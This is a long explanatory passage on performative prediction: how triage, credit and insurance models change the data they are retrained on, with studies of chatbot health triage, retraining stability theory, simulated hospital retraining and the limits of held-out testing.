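It is uncertain whether the tool caused these changes, because the study compares each department only with its own past. The first department's "before" period fell in the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when many people were avoiding hospitals, so visits would probably have risen anyway. Johns Hopkins University, where researchers developed the tool, is entitled to royalties from it, as are two of the researchers who wrote the economic analysis. The company that sells the tool belongs to the group that funded that analysis.

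Shorter visits also don't show whether patients were safer. To judge that, a hospital would need to look at the patients who went to the fast track but would have been assigned level 3 without the tool. If they did as well as similar patients did before, the tool spared them an unnecessary wait. If more of them came back seriously ill, the tool led nurses to rate some patients as less urgent than they were. A hospital can't identify these patients from its records alone, because the records don't show which level each nurse would have chosen without the tool's advice.

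### When assisted decisions become labels

This missing information becomes a bigger problem if the hospital trains its next model on the levels that nurses assigned with the AI's help. Suppose nurses working alone would put half the patients with a certain kind of stomach pain at level 3 and half at level 4. A model recommends level 4 for all of them, and the nurses who would have chosen level 3 accept the advice four times out of five.

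| Out of 100 patients | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses working alone | 50 | 50 |
| Nurses with the model's advice | 10 | 90 |

The next model is trained on new records in which level 4 counts as correct for 90% of these patients. In a test on held-out records from this set, the old recommendation matches the nurses' decisions 90% of the time instead of 50%. The hospital might conclude that the model has improved or that its advice was sound, but the test mostly measures how willing the nurses were to defer to the model and provides no new knowledge about stomach pain.

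The nurses' disagreement was useful because some of them, like the loan officer who read applicants' bank statements, may have noticed something that wasn't in the data. Once nurses defer, that information disappears from the records. A hospital could preserve some of it by asking nurses to enter a level before they see the advice, but this takes time, and nurses who know a recommendation is coming may think less carefully about their first answer.

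The tool in the NEJM AI study avoids this loop because it learns from outcomes rather than nurses' levels. But the levels can still influence the outcomes. Suppose that doctors would admit 12 in 100 patients with stomach pain if they were assigned level 3 and given a full set of tests. On the fast track, the same patients get fewer tests, and doctors admit 8. The other four go home, and some of them return the next day sicker. The hospital records 8 admissions for the first visit, which seems to confirm that these patients were not urgent. It records the return visits separately, with more alarming symptoms and vital signs.

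The choice of label therefore affects whether the mistake is visible. If the label is admission, the low score looks correct, because acting on it led to the patients being sent home. If one of those patients dies, and the hospital links the death to the first visit, the low score will look wrong. Levin and colleagues' evaluation doesn't cover retraining, so it doesn't show how large these effects are in practice. Researchers have so far studied repeated retraining in hospitals mainly through simulations.

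### Chatbots and the decision to go to hospital

Some people now consult a chatbot before deciding whether to go to hospital. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey, 25% of American adults said they used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

In the most widely reported test of such advice, also published in 2026, in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. But Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this figure rests on only four written cases, two of asthma attacks and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each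 case had 16 versions, which differed in details such as the patient's race and gender, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. The instructions also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of these four cases to six other models. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the same information came as an ordinary message from a patient and the models could answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they got the ordinary message but had to choose a lettered answer, it was 21%.

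The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because in every one of those answers the model had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the scorers scored the advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many free answers also told the patient to check or report something first and go to hospital if it was bad, and a single-message test can't follow what happens next. Changing the format could also have the opposite effect. On a separate asthma case, one model never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could write freely.

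The retest shows that 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Their advice may still be unsafe, since care later the same day may be too late for a severe asthma attack. A chatbot's confidence is little help in spotting the errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underestimated a psychiatric emergency in 23 cases and rated their confidence as high in all of them.

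Chatbots can affect a hospital's triage model even if the hospital doesn't use them, because they can change who arrives. Suppose 500 people a month come to an emergency department with a severe headache, and 15 of them (3%) have a serious cause. If chatbots persuade 200 of those with harmless headaches to stay at home, 300 people come and 5% have a serious cause. If chatbots instead send in 300 more people with harmless headaches, 800 come and 1.9% have a serious cause. The hospital's model will still predict 3% in either case. If chatbots also reassure some people who have a serious cause, the hospital may never have a record of them.

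Researchers know much less about which of these changes is happening. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. Among people who had recently used AI for health information, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past month. Gallup estimates that this represents about 14 million adults, but a quarter of adults had used AI for health, and 14% of that group would be closer to 9 million. The survey had no questions specifically about emergency care, and it can't show whether people needed the visits they skipped. Among Americans who had used AI for health information, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, which could lead to more visits.

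Other polls suggest that most people still go to professionals. PBS cites a KFF poll from February 2026 in which about 8 in 10 adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, compared with about 3 in 10 who had used AI. Some clinicians worry instead that cautious chatbots send people to emergency departments when they could have gone to an ordinary clinic. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* reports on this debate but relies on clinicians' impressions and has no count of arrivals.

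Academic studies haven't settled the question either. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, found that evidence on self-triage came largely from what people said they intended to do rather than what they did. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) compare a chatbot with a conventional online questionnaire, but they also study intentions, and they work for the company that makes both tools. To measure the effect on arrivals, researchers would need to know what a chatbot advised each user and whether that user then went to hospital, and their data would have to include people who stayed at home.

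## What repeated retraining does to a model

When a recession, a rival lender or a popular chatbot changes the people a model deals with, its owner usually retrains it on recent records. Owners do the same when the model itself caused the change, but then the new model will change the records again. The organisation goes through a cycle:

1. It deploys a model.
2. It waits for people to respond and for outcomes to arrive, and collects the new records.
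3. It fits a new model to those records, choosing the parameters with the lowest loss.
4. It deploys the new model and goes back to step 2.

Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. If θₜ is the model in use in round t, the next model is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

where D(θₜ) is the data that θₜ brings about. The cycle ends if refitting returns the model already in use. That model is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would fit the data it produces any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's result about published forecasts.

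### Three ways the cycle can go

Suppose a model makes one prediction for a group of similar people, and the group's rate of bad outcomes is 10% plus ε times that prediction. The first prediction is 0, and each new model predicts the rate in the latest records.

| Prediction | ε = 0.5 | ε = −0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 fit | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After 2 fits | 15% | 5% | 22% |
| After 3 fits | 17.5% | 7.5% | 36.4% |
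| After 4 fits | 18.8% | 6.3% | 53.7% |
| In the end | 20% | 6.7% | No limit |

A positive ε makes the prediction self-fulfilling, as when a high predicted default risk leads a lender to set larger instalments, which make default more likely. A negative ε makes it self-defeating, as when a high triage score gets a patient treated sooner, which lowers the risk. If ε is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at 10% / (1 − ε), where a prediction p equals 10% + εp.

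If ε is above 1, each increase in the prediction raises the outcome rate by even more. The formula has no upper limit, although a real rate can't exceed 100%. With ε at 1.2, the sixth model predicts 99%, and later models would predict that everyone will default.

### The condition for settling

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

ε < γ/β

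The three symbols describe the data and the loss function:

- ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the most that the distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The theorem measures this movement by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both the amount of earth and how far it has to travel. Only the size of the response matters, so 0.5 and −0.5 in the example both count as 0.5.
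- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, a minimum for how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is large, the records determine the best parameters firmly.
- β is the *smoothness* of the loss, a maximum for how much its slope can change when a record or a parameter changes by one unit. When β is large, a small change in the records can move the best parameters a long way.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ and β both equal 2 in the example, so the condition is ε < 1, which matches the table. Retraining can fail if any of the theorem's assumptions is missing. For instance, if the loss is a straight line, retraining can alternate between two extreme models forever, even when the data barely respond to the model.

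For credit scores, the response may be weak enough for the predictions to settle. Duarte and Fonseca estimated that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for borrowers with bad records. If that roughly corresponds to an ε of 0.13, the predictions in the example would settle quickly, at 11.5%. But the estimate is a minimum, and it comes from a difference of only five points in people's scores.

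The time needed is a bigger problem for lenders. With ε at 0.5, it takes five fits to get within one point of the stable prediction. A lender that waits two years to see who defaults would need a decade, and the economy would change in the meantime. Borrowers may also take years to learn how to respond to a new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to this problem when an organisation has to learn from real responses.

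### A stable model can be a bad one

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which is its loss on the data it produces itself. It need not be stable. With ε at 0.5 in the example, the stable prediction of 20% is exactly right and has an expected squared error of 0.16. A prediction of 0% is ten points too low, but only 10% of people then default, and the expected squared error is only 0.10. This prediction is optimal, and it is also better for the borrowers because half as many default. Retraining would change it after one round, because the default rate in the records would be 10%.

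With ε at 0.8, retraining settles on a prediction of 50%, which has an error of 0.25, the highest of any prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems of this kind, in which ε is below γ/β and retraining reliably leads to the worst model.

Choosing the optimal model instead doesn't necessarily protect people either. With the same ε of 0.8, a prediction of 0% leads to a default rate of 10%, and a prediction of 100% leads to a rate of 90%. Both predictions have an error of 0.10, so an organisation that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the one that leads to fewer defaults.

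Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, explain this by splitting the expected squared error into two parts:

error = (prediction − actual rate)² + actual rate × (1 − actual rate)

The second part of the error measures how unpredictable individual outcomes are, and is largest when the outcome rate is 50%. An organisation that can influence this rate can therefore reduce its error by pushing it towards 0% or 100%, even if its predictions become less truthful. Tsoy and colleagues find that when predictions are self-fulfilling, the optimal prediction is biased towards these extremes.

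When predictions are self-defeating, the bias is towards 50%. With ε at −0.5, the optimal prediction is 17.5%, but the actual rate is 1.25%. A hospital using that prediction would exaggerate the danger so that patients got more care. This would help those patients, but it would take up staff time that others need, and doctors who noticed the exaggeration might stop acting on the score. Ordinary fitting, which ignores people's responses, can also distort predictions. In one self-defeating version of Tsoy and colleagues' model, it produced a larger bias than optimising did.

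The distinction between stable and optimal models matters less when the response is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a record changes by one unit. In the example, 2Lε/γ equals ε. The two predictions are within one percentage point of each other if ε is 0.01, but the theorem allows a gap of 50 points if ε is 0.5.

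### Retraining away the benefit of a warning

In the column for ε = −0.5, the model that predicts 10% brings the rate of bad outcomes down to 5%. Retraining then lowers the prediction, staff take less care, and the rate settles at 6.7%. A hospital with 1,000 such patients would have 67 bad outcomes a year, compared with 50 if it had never retrained the model. The final prediction is accurate only for the patients' risk under current care.

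Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that if a higher risk score always leads to more preventive action, the scores from successive retrained models swing above and below a single value. If the response is weak, the swings die down, and the score ends up predicting the risk that remains after the action it prompts. If the response is strong, the score ends up alternating between two values. In their example of the danger, a high predicted risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, so the next model is trained on data with little flu, and its low prediction suggests that nobody needs the vaccine.

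Keeping older records in the training data can reduce the swings. With ε at −1, the predictions in the example alternate between 10% and 0% forever. If the hospital trained each model on the last two rounds together, the swings would shrink until the predictions settled at 5%. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining settle for a wider class of problems.

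### Thresholds break the theorem

The theorem assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such assumptions "patently false in practice". Doctors often treat everyone above a certain risk score, so a tiny increase in a patient's score can change whether that patient is treated.

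Repeated retraining can make a model's predictions alternate instead of settling, as with the hospital alarm from the discussion of triage. It flags 100 patients whose risk of death is 30% with ordinary care and 6% with immediate attention. Suppose it flags anyone with a predicted risk above 18%. After a year of immediate attention, the recorded death rate is 6%, so the retrained model no longer flags such patients. The next year, 30 of 100 similar patients die, and the model retrained on that year's data flags them again. Deaths keep alternating between 6 and 30. No prediction is stable, because any prediction above 18% leads to a death rate of 6% and any prediction below it leads to a rate of 30%.

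Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the organisation choose between several models at random. A *stable mixture* of models always exists, however the models affect the data. In the alarm example, the hospital could predict slightly more than 18% on half of all days and slightly less on the others. On average 18 of the 100 patients would die, and no single prediction would fit the combined records better. This would end the endless retraining but would not make the patients any safer. The original alarm, which predicted 30% and looked badly wrong, led to only 6 deaths.

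The number of deployments needed to find a stable mixture grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and Farina and Perdomo prove that no method that must be highly accurate can do much better in the worst case. That may be practical for a social media company that releases a new model a few dozen times a year. A lender that waits two years for its labels would need 20 years for even ten deployments.

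### Simulated hospitals

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated how retraining might affect a realistic model. They took intensive care records from a Boston hospital and altered the outcomes as if clinicians had adopted the model's predictions as the patients' labels, so a false alarm entered the records as a real case. When the simulated clinicians trusted the model completely, its false positive rate grew uncontrollably with each update, as it did in the simulated bank that labelled every application it blocked as fraud.

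In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues assumed instead that staff prevent some of the outcomes the model predicts. They used records of 130,000 patients from the Boston hospital and five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system. For the retraining test, they divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model to predict deaths using one period's records, applied it to the next period, changed some recorded deaths to survivals, retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

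In the mildest version, staff saved 5% of the patients the model correctly flagged. After one retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if nobody had acted on the predictions. When the model was set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag fell from 44% to 27%. Averaged over all rounds, this share was 60% with no intervention, 48% when staff saved 5% of correctly flagged patients and 41% when they saved half. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out the patients whose care the model had changed, or marking them in the data, but neither method fully restored the model's performance.

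These figures overstate the damage from successful treatment alone, because the simulation also assumes that staff neglect some patients with low scores and that 1% of those the model correctly rated as safe die as a result. In the mildest version, if 100 in every 1,000 patients would die without the model, staff would prevent 4 or 5 of the 90 deaths it predicts, but about 4 of the 396 unflagged patients who would otherwise have survived would die of neglect. The model would therefore barely help patients. Some of the fall in measured accuracy may also come from patients who survived because of a warning that the test then counted as false.

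A model can also spoil the training data for a different model that the hospital builds later. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a tool that predicts acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict deaths from the resulting records. Of the 1,074 deaths in the original training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. When staff in the simulation prevented half of the injuries that the first tool correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths were no longer in the records. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the share of survivors it correctly identified fell from 63% to 54%. Excluding or marking the affected patients made no noticeable difference at this level of use.

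When several models are in use at once, acting on one model's prediction can make another's out of date. If a kidney warning leads a doctor to change a patient's drugs, a mortality score from an hour earlier no longer reflects the patient's condition. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation of this case, staff acted on predictions in random order, and the randomness in the system grew exponentially as they acted on more of them.

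Adam and colleagues' model produces too many alarms, while Vaid and colleagues' retrained mortality model underestimates risk, because the two simulations make different assumptions about how a prediction changes a label. Adam and colleagues assume that a high score can make the label positive, which suits a diagnosis that a doctor records after seeing the score. Vaid and colleagues' assumption, that a high score can make the label negative, suits deaths, which a doctor may prevent but won't record just because a model predicted them.

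### Lenders that retrain on each other's customers

Lenders also share a population, so each one retrains on data that depend on its competitors' models as well as its own. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows that retraining settles in this case if the squares of the lenders' εβ/γ values sum to less than 1. For one lender, this is the original condition. With four identical lenders, the condition requires each value to be below 0.5, and with 25 it requires each to be below 0.2. Competition therefore makes it harder to guarantee that retraining will settle, even if no lender's model has become more influential.

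In some markets the response is far too strong for a guarantee like this. If borrowers always choose the cheapest loan, a tiny cut in one lender's rate can win it every customer. *Game Dynamics in Multi-agent Performative Prediction* studies such a mortgage market, in which two banks each choose an interest rate and a minimum credit score. Another version of the work, *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025), shows that the banks can still settle if they gradually shift towards whichever strategy has been earning more. They may end up behaving identically, or one may accept people with worse credit and charge them more. The result covers only two banks with two strategies each, while a real lender can set any rate and has many competitors.

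### Outside changes and pilot schemes

Some of the records that a lender collects will not depend on its model at all. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write α for the share of the data that outside forces determine, and show that the condition for retraining to keep up then becomes

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β)

If half the data are independent of the model, the response can be twice as strong before retraining fails to converge. In the example, an ε of 1.2 would act like 0.6. If the unaffected half had a default rate of 10%, the predictions would settle at 25% instead of growing without limit.

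But outside conditions also move the stable point. If a recession added 4 points to everyone's default rate, the stable prediction would rise by 10 points, from 25% to 35%, because higher predictions would cause further defaults. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining on the latest data works well when outside conditions change slowly, but can do badly when they change quickly and unpredictably.

An organisation that tries a model on a small group first may still not avoid these problems. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study what a pilot can reveal when both the pilot group and the wider population react to the model. In one of their examples, a German employment service tests a model in Bavaria. The model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and job centres offer training to people at high risk. In the worst case, people in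 the pilot behave in ways that confirm the predictions while the rest of the country does the opposite, so the model looks accurate in the pilot but fails when it is used nationally.

Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how large the error could be and illustrate them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. The more people the service assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee about the rest of the population. A service that wants its predictions to change people's lives therefore has to accept less certainty about their accuracy. These are worst-case limits, so the actual error could be much smaller.

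### How little anyone has measured

A lender that knew how people would respond wouldn't need repeated rounds of retraining. If it knew that ε was 0.5, it could calculate the stable prediction of 20% from the first set of records. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) prove in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* that an organisation can estimate performative risk from old records alone if it knows that the response follows a particular linear formula. If the response could take any form, no method can guarantee a good model from those records.

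How real populations respond to successive models is mostly unknown. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has deployed a series of models and recorded people's responses to each. Such an experiment would be expensive and possibly unethical, and it would cover only the models it tested. Researchers therefore make assumptions about how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit records but used a formula to determine how borrowers would change their features. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) uses an entirely artificial loan market in which higher interest rates drive away the safest borrowers.

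The theorem's definition of ε is also hard to apply to people. It measures how the data respond to the model's parameters, but borrowers rarely see parameters; they see an approval, a refusal or an interest rate. A lender could change many parameters without changing any decision, or affect thousands of people by changing one threshold.

*REFLEX* (Nagarajan, 2026) proposes a more practical measure for dealers in financial markets, who retrain their pricing models on the trades their own prices attract. A dealer can estimate the measure from its past quotes and trades. A value above 1 means errors grow from one round of retraining to the next, and ordinary retraining was unstable at 1.21. Using 36 years of public market data, Nagarajan estimates that the margin of safety is more than four times smaller in a crisis than in calm conditions. If lending behaves similarly, a bank that measured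 its borrowers' response in a good year could find its retraining unstable in a recession, when it is most likely to retrain.

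## Why tests before deployment miss these effects

A held-out test can't show whether a bank's retraining will become unstable in a recession, because the test uses records that borrowers produced under an earlier decision rule. Those records can be consistent with very different versions of D(θ), the data that people will produce under the new rule. The test is still useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a simpler formula would do just as well.

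### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose a car insurer has recorded how 10,000 customers brake, without telling them or using the data in its prices. Half of them often brake hard and file 8 claims a year per 100 drivers. The other half brake gently and file 4. The insurer's model predicts exactly these rates and passes its test on held-out data. The insurer then offers a discount for gentle braking, and 2,000 of the drivers who often brake hard start braking gently to get it.

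Whether claims fall depends on why drivers who brake hard crash more. If they follow other cars too closely, the 2,000 drivers brake gently by leaving more room, and their claims fall to 4 per 100. If they drive in busy city traffic, which causes both the hard braking and the crashes, they learn to press the pedal more softly but still file 8 claims per 100.

| | Past records | After the discount, if close following causes the crashes | After the discount, if city traffic causes the crashes |
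|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who brake gently | 5,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Claims the model predicts from them | 200 | 280 | 280 |
| Claims they file | 200 | 280 | 360 |
| Claims from all 10,000 drivers | 600 | 520 | 600 |

The discount could prevent 80 claims a year or none. If it prevents none, the drivers who receive it will cost the insurer $320,000 a year more than the model predicts, at $4,000 a claim.

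The past records are identical in both worlds, so any test that uses only those records will give the same result in both. Choosing a different measure of accuracy would not change this, and collecting ten times as many records would only give the insurer more precise estimates of the old claim rates, 4% and 8%. After the discount, the gentle brakers' claim rate will be 4% in one world and 5.1% in the other. Any single forecast will therefore be wrong by at least 0.55 percentage points in at least one of them.

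*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisations can sometimes use past records to estimate the effects of a new rule before they deploy it. The method, called *off-policy evaluation*, compares similar people who received different decisions. For example, if the insurer had once tried a braking discount in a single region, it could look at what happened to claims there. An automated system rarely leaves such records, because it gives everyone with the same features the same score. If people made the decisions, unrecorded reasons like a loan officer's can distort the comparison.

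### Umbrellas and interest rates

A held-out test is more trustworthy when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which takes only a good forecast because the umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use the term predictive optimization for using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. In reply to Kleinberg and colleagues, they argue that choosing the best action required some knowledge of its effects in every policy problem they found, even Kleinberg and colleagues' main example, whether to replace a patient's hip or knee.

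The umbrella comparison partly fits lending. If a bank only approves or refuses a standard loan, its decision changes who borrows, but a given borrower's chance of repaying may stay much the same. If it uses the model to set interest rates, it changes the instalments and therefore the risk. A held-out test is better evidence for an approval rule than for a pricing rule. In both cases, though, the test leaves out the people the bank used to refuse, which can make the measured bad-loan rate far too low.

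A test also repeats any mistake in the choice of label. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a widely used American algorithm for enrolling patients in a healthcare programme, which used medical costs as a proxy for medical need. It seemed equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when judged against costs. But Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced more barriers to getting care. When researchers compared the predictions with more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities.

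Finally, most tests leave out the staff who will use the score. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) consider a tool that advises judges on whom to release before trial. Its developers might guarantee that certain thresholds keep racial disparity in treatment below a given level. But a judge who follows the advice only some of the time is in effect using different thresholds, so the guarantee no longer holds.

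Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky, where in 2011 the state began requiring judges to consider a risk score, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail unless they gave a reason not to. According to a summary by Liu, Raji and colleagues, a study by Alex Albright found that judges became more lenient overall, but more so towards white defendants than towards Black defendants at the same risk level. The racial difference had been negligible before the change. Because the study compares periods before and after the law, other changes in the courts may have contributed. Testing the score's accuracy beforehand could not have shown how judges would use it.

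### What developers learn to measure

Selbst and colleagues trace the habit of ignoring such effects to the first day of a typical computer science course. Students learn to describe a system as a black box, defined by its inputs and outputs, without asking where either came from. Later they learn to admire code that works in any setting. Predicting whether a borrower will default and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend are both classification problems, so the same software package can be used for both.

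Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow from this way of thinking. The *ripple effect trap*, the one closest to performative prediction, is the failure to see how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns this idea into questions that require developers to list the behaviour changes they intend and try to imagine unintended ones.

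Researchers have good reasons to like fixed tests. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who credits the success of data science to shared datasets, open code and competition on the same benchmarks. A researcher can show fairly quickly that a new model beats the old ones on a public set of loan records. Showing that it leaves borrowers better off would require a willing lender and several years, so researchers who have to publish regularly will usually choose the benchmark.

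It is less clear how much of this habit engineers take into industry. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers about their work for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. One said that researchers mostly test on fixed datasets, while companies mostly keep changing theirs. Another described a "mindset shift" after leaving academia. These comments suggest that universities do emphasise benchmarks, but also that engineers can unlearn the habit. Selbst and colleagues argue from their knowledge of the field and did not survey courses or students.

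Researchers disagree about how much fairness research widens developers' view. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that it makes AI researchers more aware of the society around their inventions and strengthens their sense of civic responsibility. Selbst and colleagues are more critical, because almost all the fairness papers they discuss consider only a model, its inputs and its outputs. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) falls somewhere in between, describing fairness research as an early and flawed way of studying technology and society together. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Critch's recommended reading includes Selbst and colleagues' paper, and fairness research also produced the work on delayed impact, which modelled what happens to borrowers' scores after a loan.

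### Vendors and divided responsibility

The people who test a model often never see it in use. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues, many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own models, so they adopt a public one or buy one from a vendor. The vendor usually developed the model for a different population, task or setting. Vendors rarely disclose their methods, which they treat as trade secrets, and privacy concerns often prevent the data from being shared. The buyer therefore can't rely on the vendor's accuracy figures or easily check them.

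A model's performance in a hospital can fall far short of its vendor's results. The American software company Epic makes a widely used model designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. So many alerts can lead staff to ignore even the correct ones. The test is strong evidence that a vendor's results may not carry over to another hospital, but weaker evidence that vendors overlook feedback, since a model can fail in a new hospital simply because the patients are different.

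Responsibility is also divided within organisations. When Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a similar system, executives approved the money, nurse practitioners trained the users, and compliance staff checked the legal rules. If doctors began treating flagged patients sooner, the nurses might notice within a week, while the people who retrain the model would see only that more flagged patients had survived.

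In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google use the term "analysis debt" for the difficulty of predicting, before release, how a model will behave once it influences its own training data. They also warn that when companies separate research from engineering too sharply, the engineers receive models as black boxes.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes a *hidden feedback loop*, in which two systems affect each other through the outside world, as harder to study than a model that selects its own future records, as a lender's does. The paper gives the example of two stock-market models at different investment companies. An improvement or a bug in one model changes how its company trades, which changes prices, and the other model reacts to the new prices.

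Lending and car insurance models could form a feedback loop, because American insurers have used credit scores to predict claims. Suppose a bank raises a borrower's interest rate and the borrower misses a payment. Their credit score falls, their insurer charges more, and they have less money for the next loan payment. Neither company's test includes the other's model. Sculley and colleagues point out that other teams may start using a model's predictions without telling the people who built it, so the builders may not know which loops to look for.

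### Slow outcomes and quick results

Feedback loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually, as Sculley and colleagues point out, and in lending and insurance they usually do. If the insurer in the braking example were a tenth of the size, 700 customers would receive the discount. They would file about 28 claims a year in one world and 36 in the other. The number could easily vary by five or more through chance alone, so the insurer might need several years to tell which world it was in.

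By then, the people who built the model may have left. Several engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study complained that staff turnover made it hard to keep checking data. When someone who set the limits on what counts as a normal value changes jobs, their successor may not understand why the limits are there.

By contrast, an accuracy figure is available as soon as the model is built. One of the engineers criticised teams that only "show off these nice precision-recall curves to our bosses", and wanted them to report the business measures that everyone else in the company has to meet. (A precision-recall curve plots the share of cases a model catches against the share of its alarms that are correct.) Shankar and colleagues found that successful teams used such measures, for example by fully releasing a new model only if it increased the share of people who subscribed.

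Business measures are an improvement because they come from the model's actual use, but they mainly record what the company gains. A lender's profits, for example, don't show how many good applicants it refused. Accuracy can even rise because a model does harm. The radiotherapy model in the discussion of triage became more accurate because it led doctors to withhold treatment that worked, so a team rewarded for accuracy would have been rewarded for this harm.

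Buyers have their own reasons to prefer an accuracy figure. Wang and colleagues suggest that predictive optimization appeals to policymakers because it seems to let them adopt whichever rule predicts best instead of debating hard choices about who deserves help. Evaluating the policy itself means finding out what it caused, which is slow and expensive and often gives an incomplete answer.

### Whether developers already know

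Developers may not trust held-out tests to predict how a model will behave in use. The title of Shankar and colleagues' study comes from an engineer who told them that nobody has a good idea how a model will behave until it is in use. Ten of the 18 engineers in the study described releasing models in stages, often to a small share of customers first. Ten described updating their test data to include failures from use.

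But their everyday monitoring mostly checks for broken data. One engineer gave the example of a dataset that covered only 40 of the 50 states it should have. Another estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. In the braking example, such monitoring would raise the same alert in both worlds, because 2,000 drivers suddenly brake differently in both. Only the claims would show whether those drivers had become safer.

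Releasing the discount to a few customers first would be more informative, because they would be responding to the real offer. But some effects appear only at full scale. Liu, Raji and colleagues mention a digital health programme that did well in a pilot and failed in a larger trial. The charity running it had few staff, so each additional patient meant slower help for the others.

Lenders and insurers have known about selection for much longer than most machine-learning engineers have. Researchers were reviewing methods of reject inference in 1993, and the British lender that Banasik and Crook studied sometimes approved almost everyone to get complete records. Liu, Raji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that lending has a literature on the missing outcomes. Insurers have dealt with adverse selection and moral hazard for generations, and one of them ran the year-long experiment on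 how rental drivers respond to monitoring.

Academic reviews can easily miss this knowledge. Fybish and Susnjak write that practitioners have no straightforward way to judge how serious performativity is in a particular use. They may be right, but they base this view on a review of 84 works, found mainly by searching for the words "performative" and "prediction" in publications from 2019 onwards. Such a search will miss most research on reject inference, which is older or uses different terms, and it can't establish what a bank's credit department knows.

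Expertise doesn't always spread within an organisation either. A bank's credit modellers may have worried about missing outcomes for decades while its fraud team labels every application it blocks as fraud, a practice that Pombal and colleagues describe as common. Both teams face the problem of selective labels, but the fraud team may not know about reject inference.

### Knowledge, data or incentives

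Credit modellers mainly lack data. They know which outcomes are missing, but test loans are expensive, and they rarely get a chance like Duarte and Fonseca's to measure how much a low score contributes to default.

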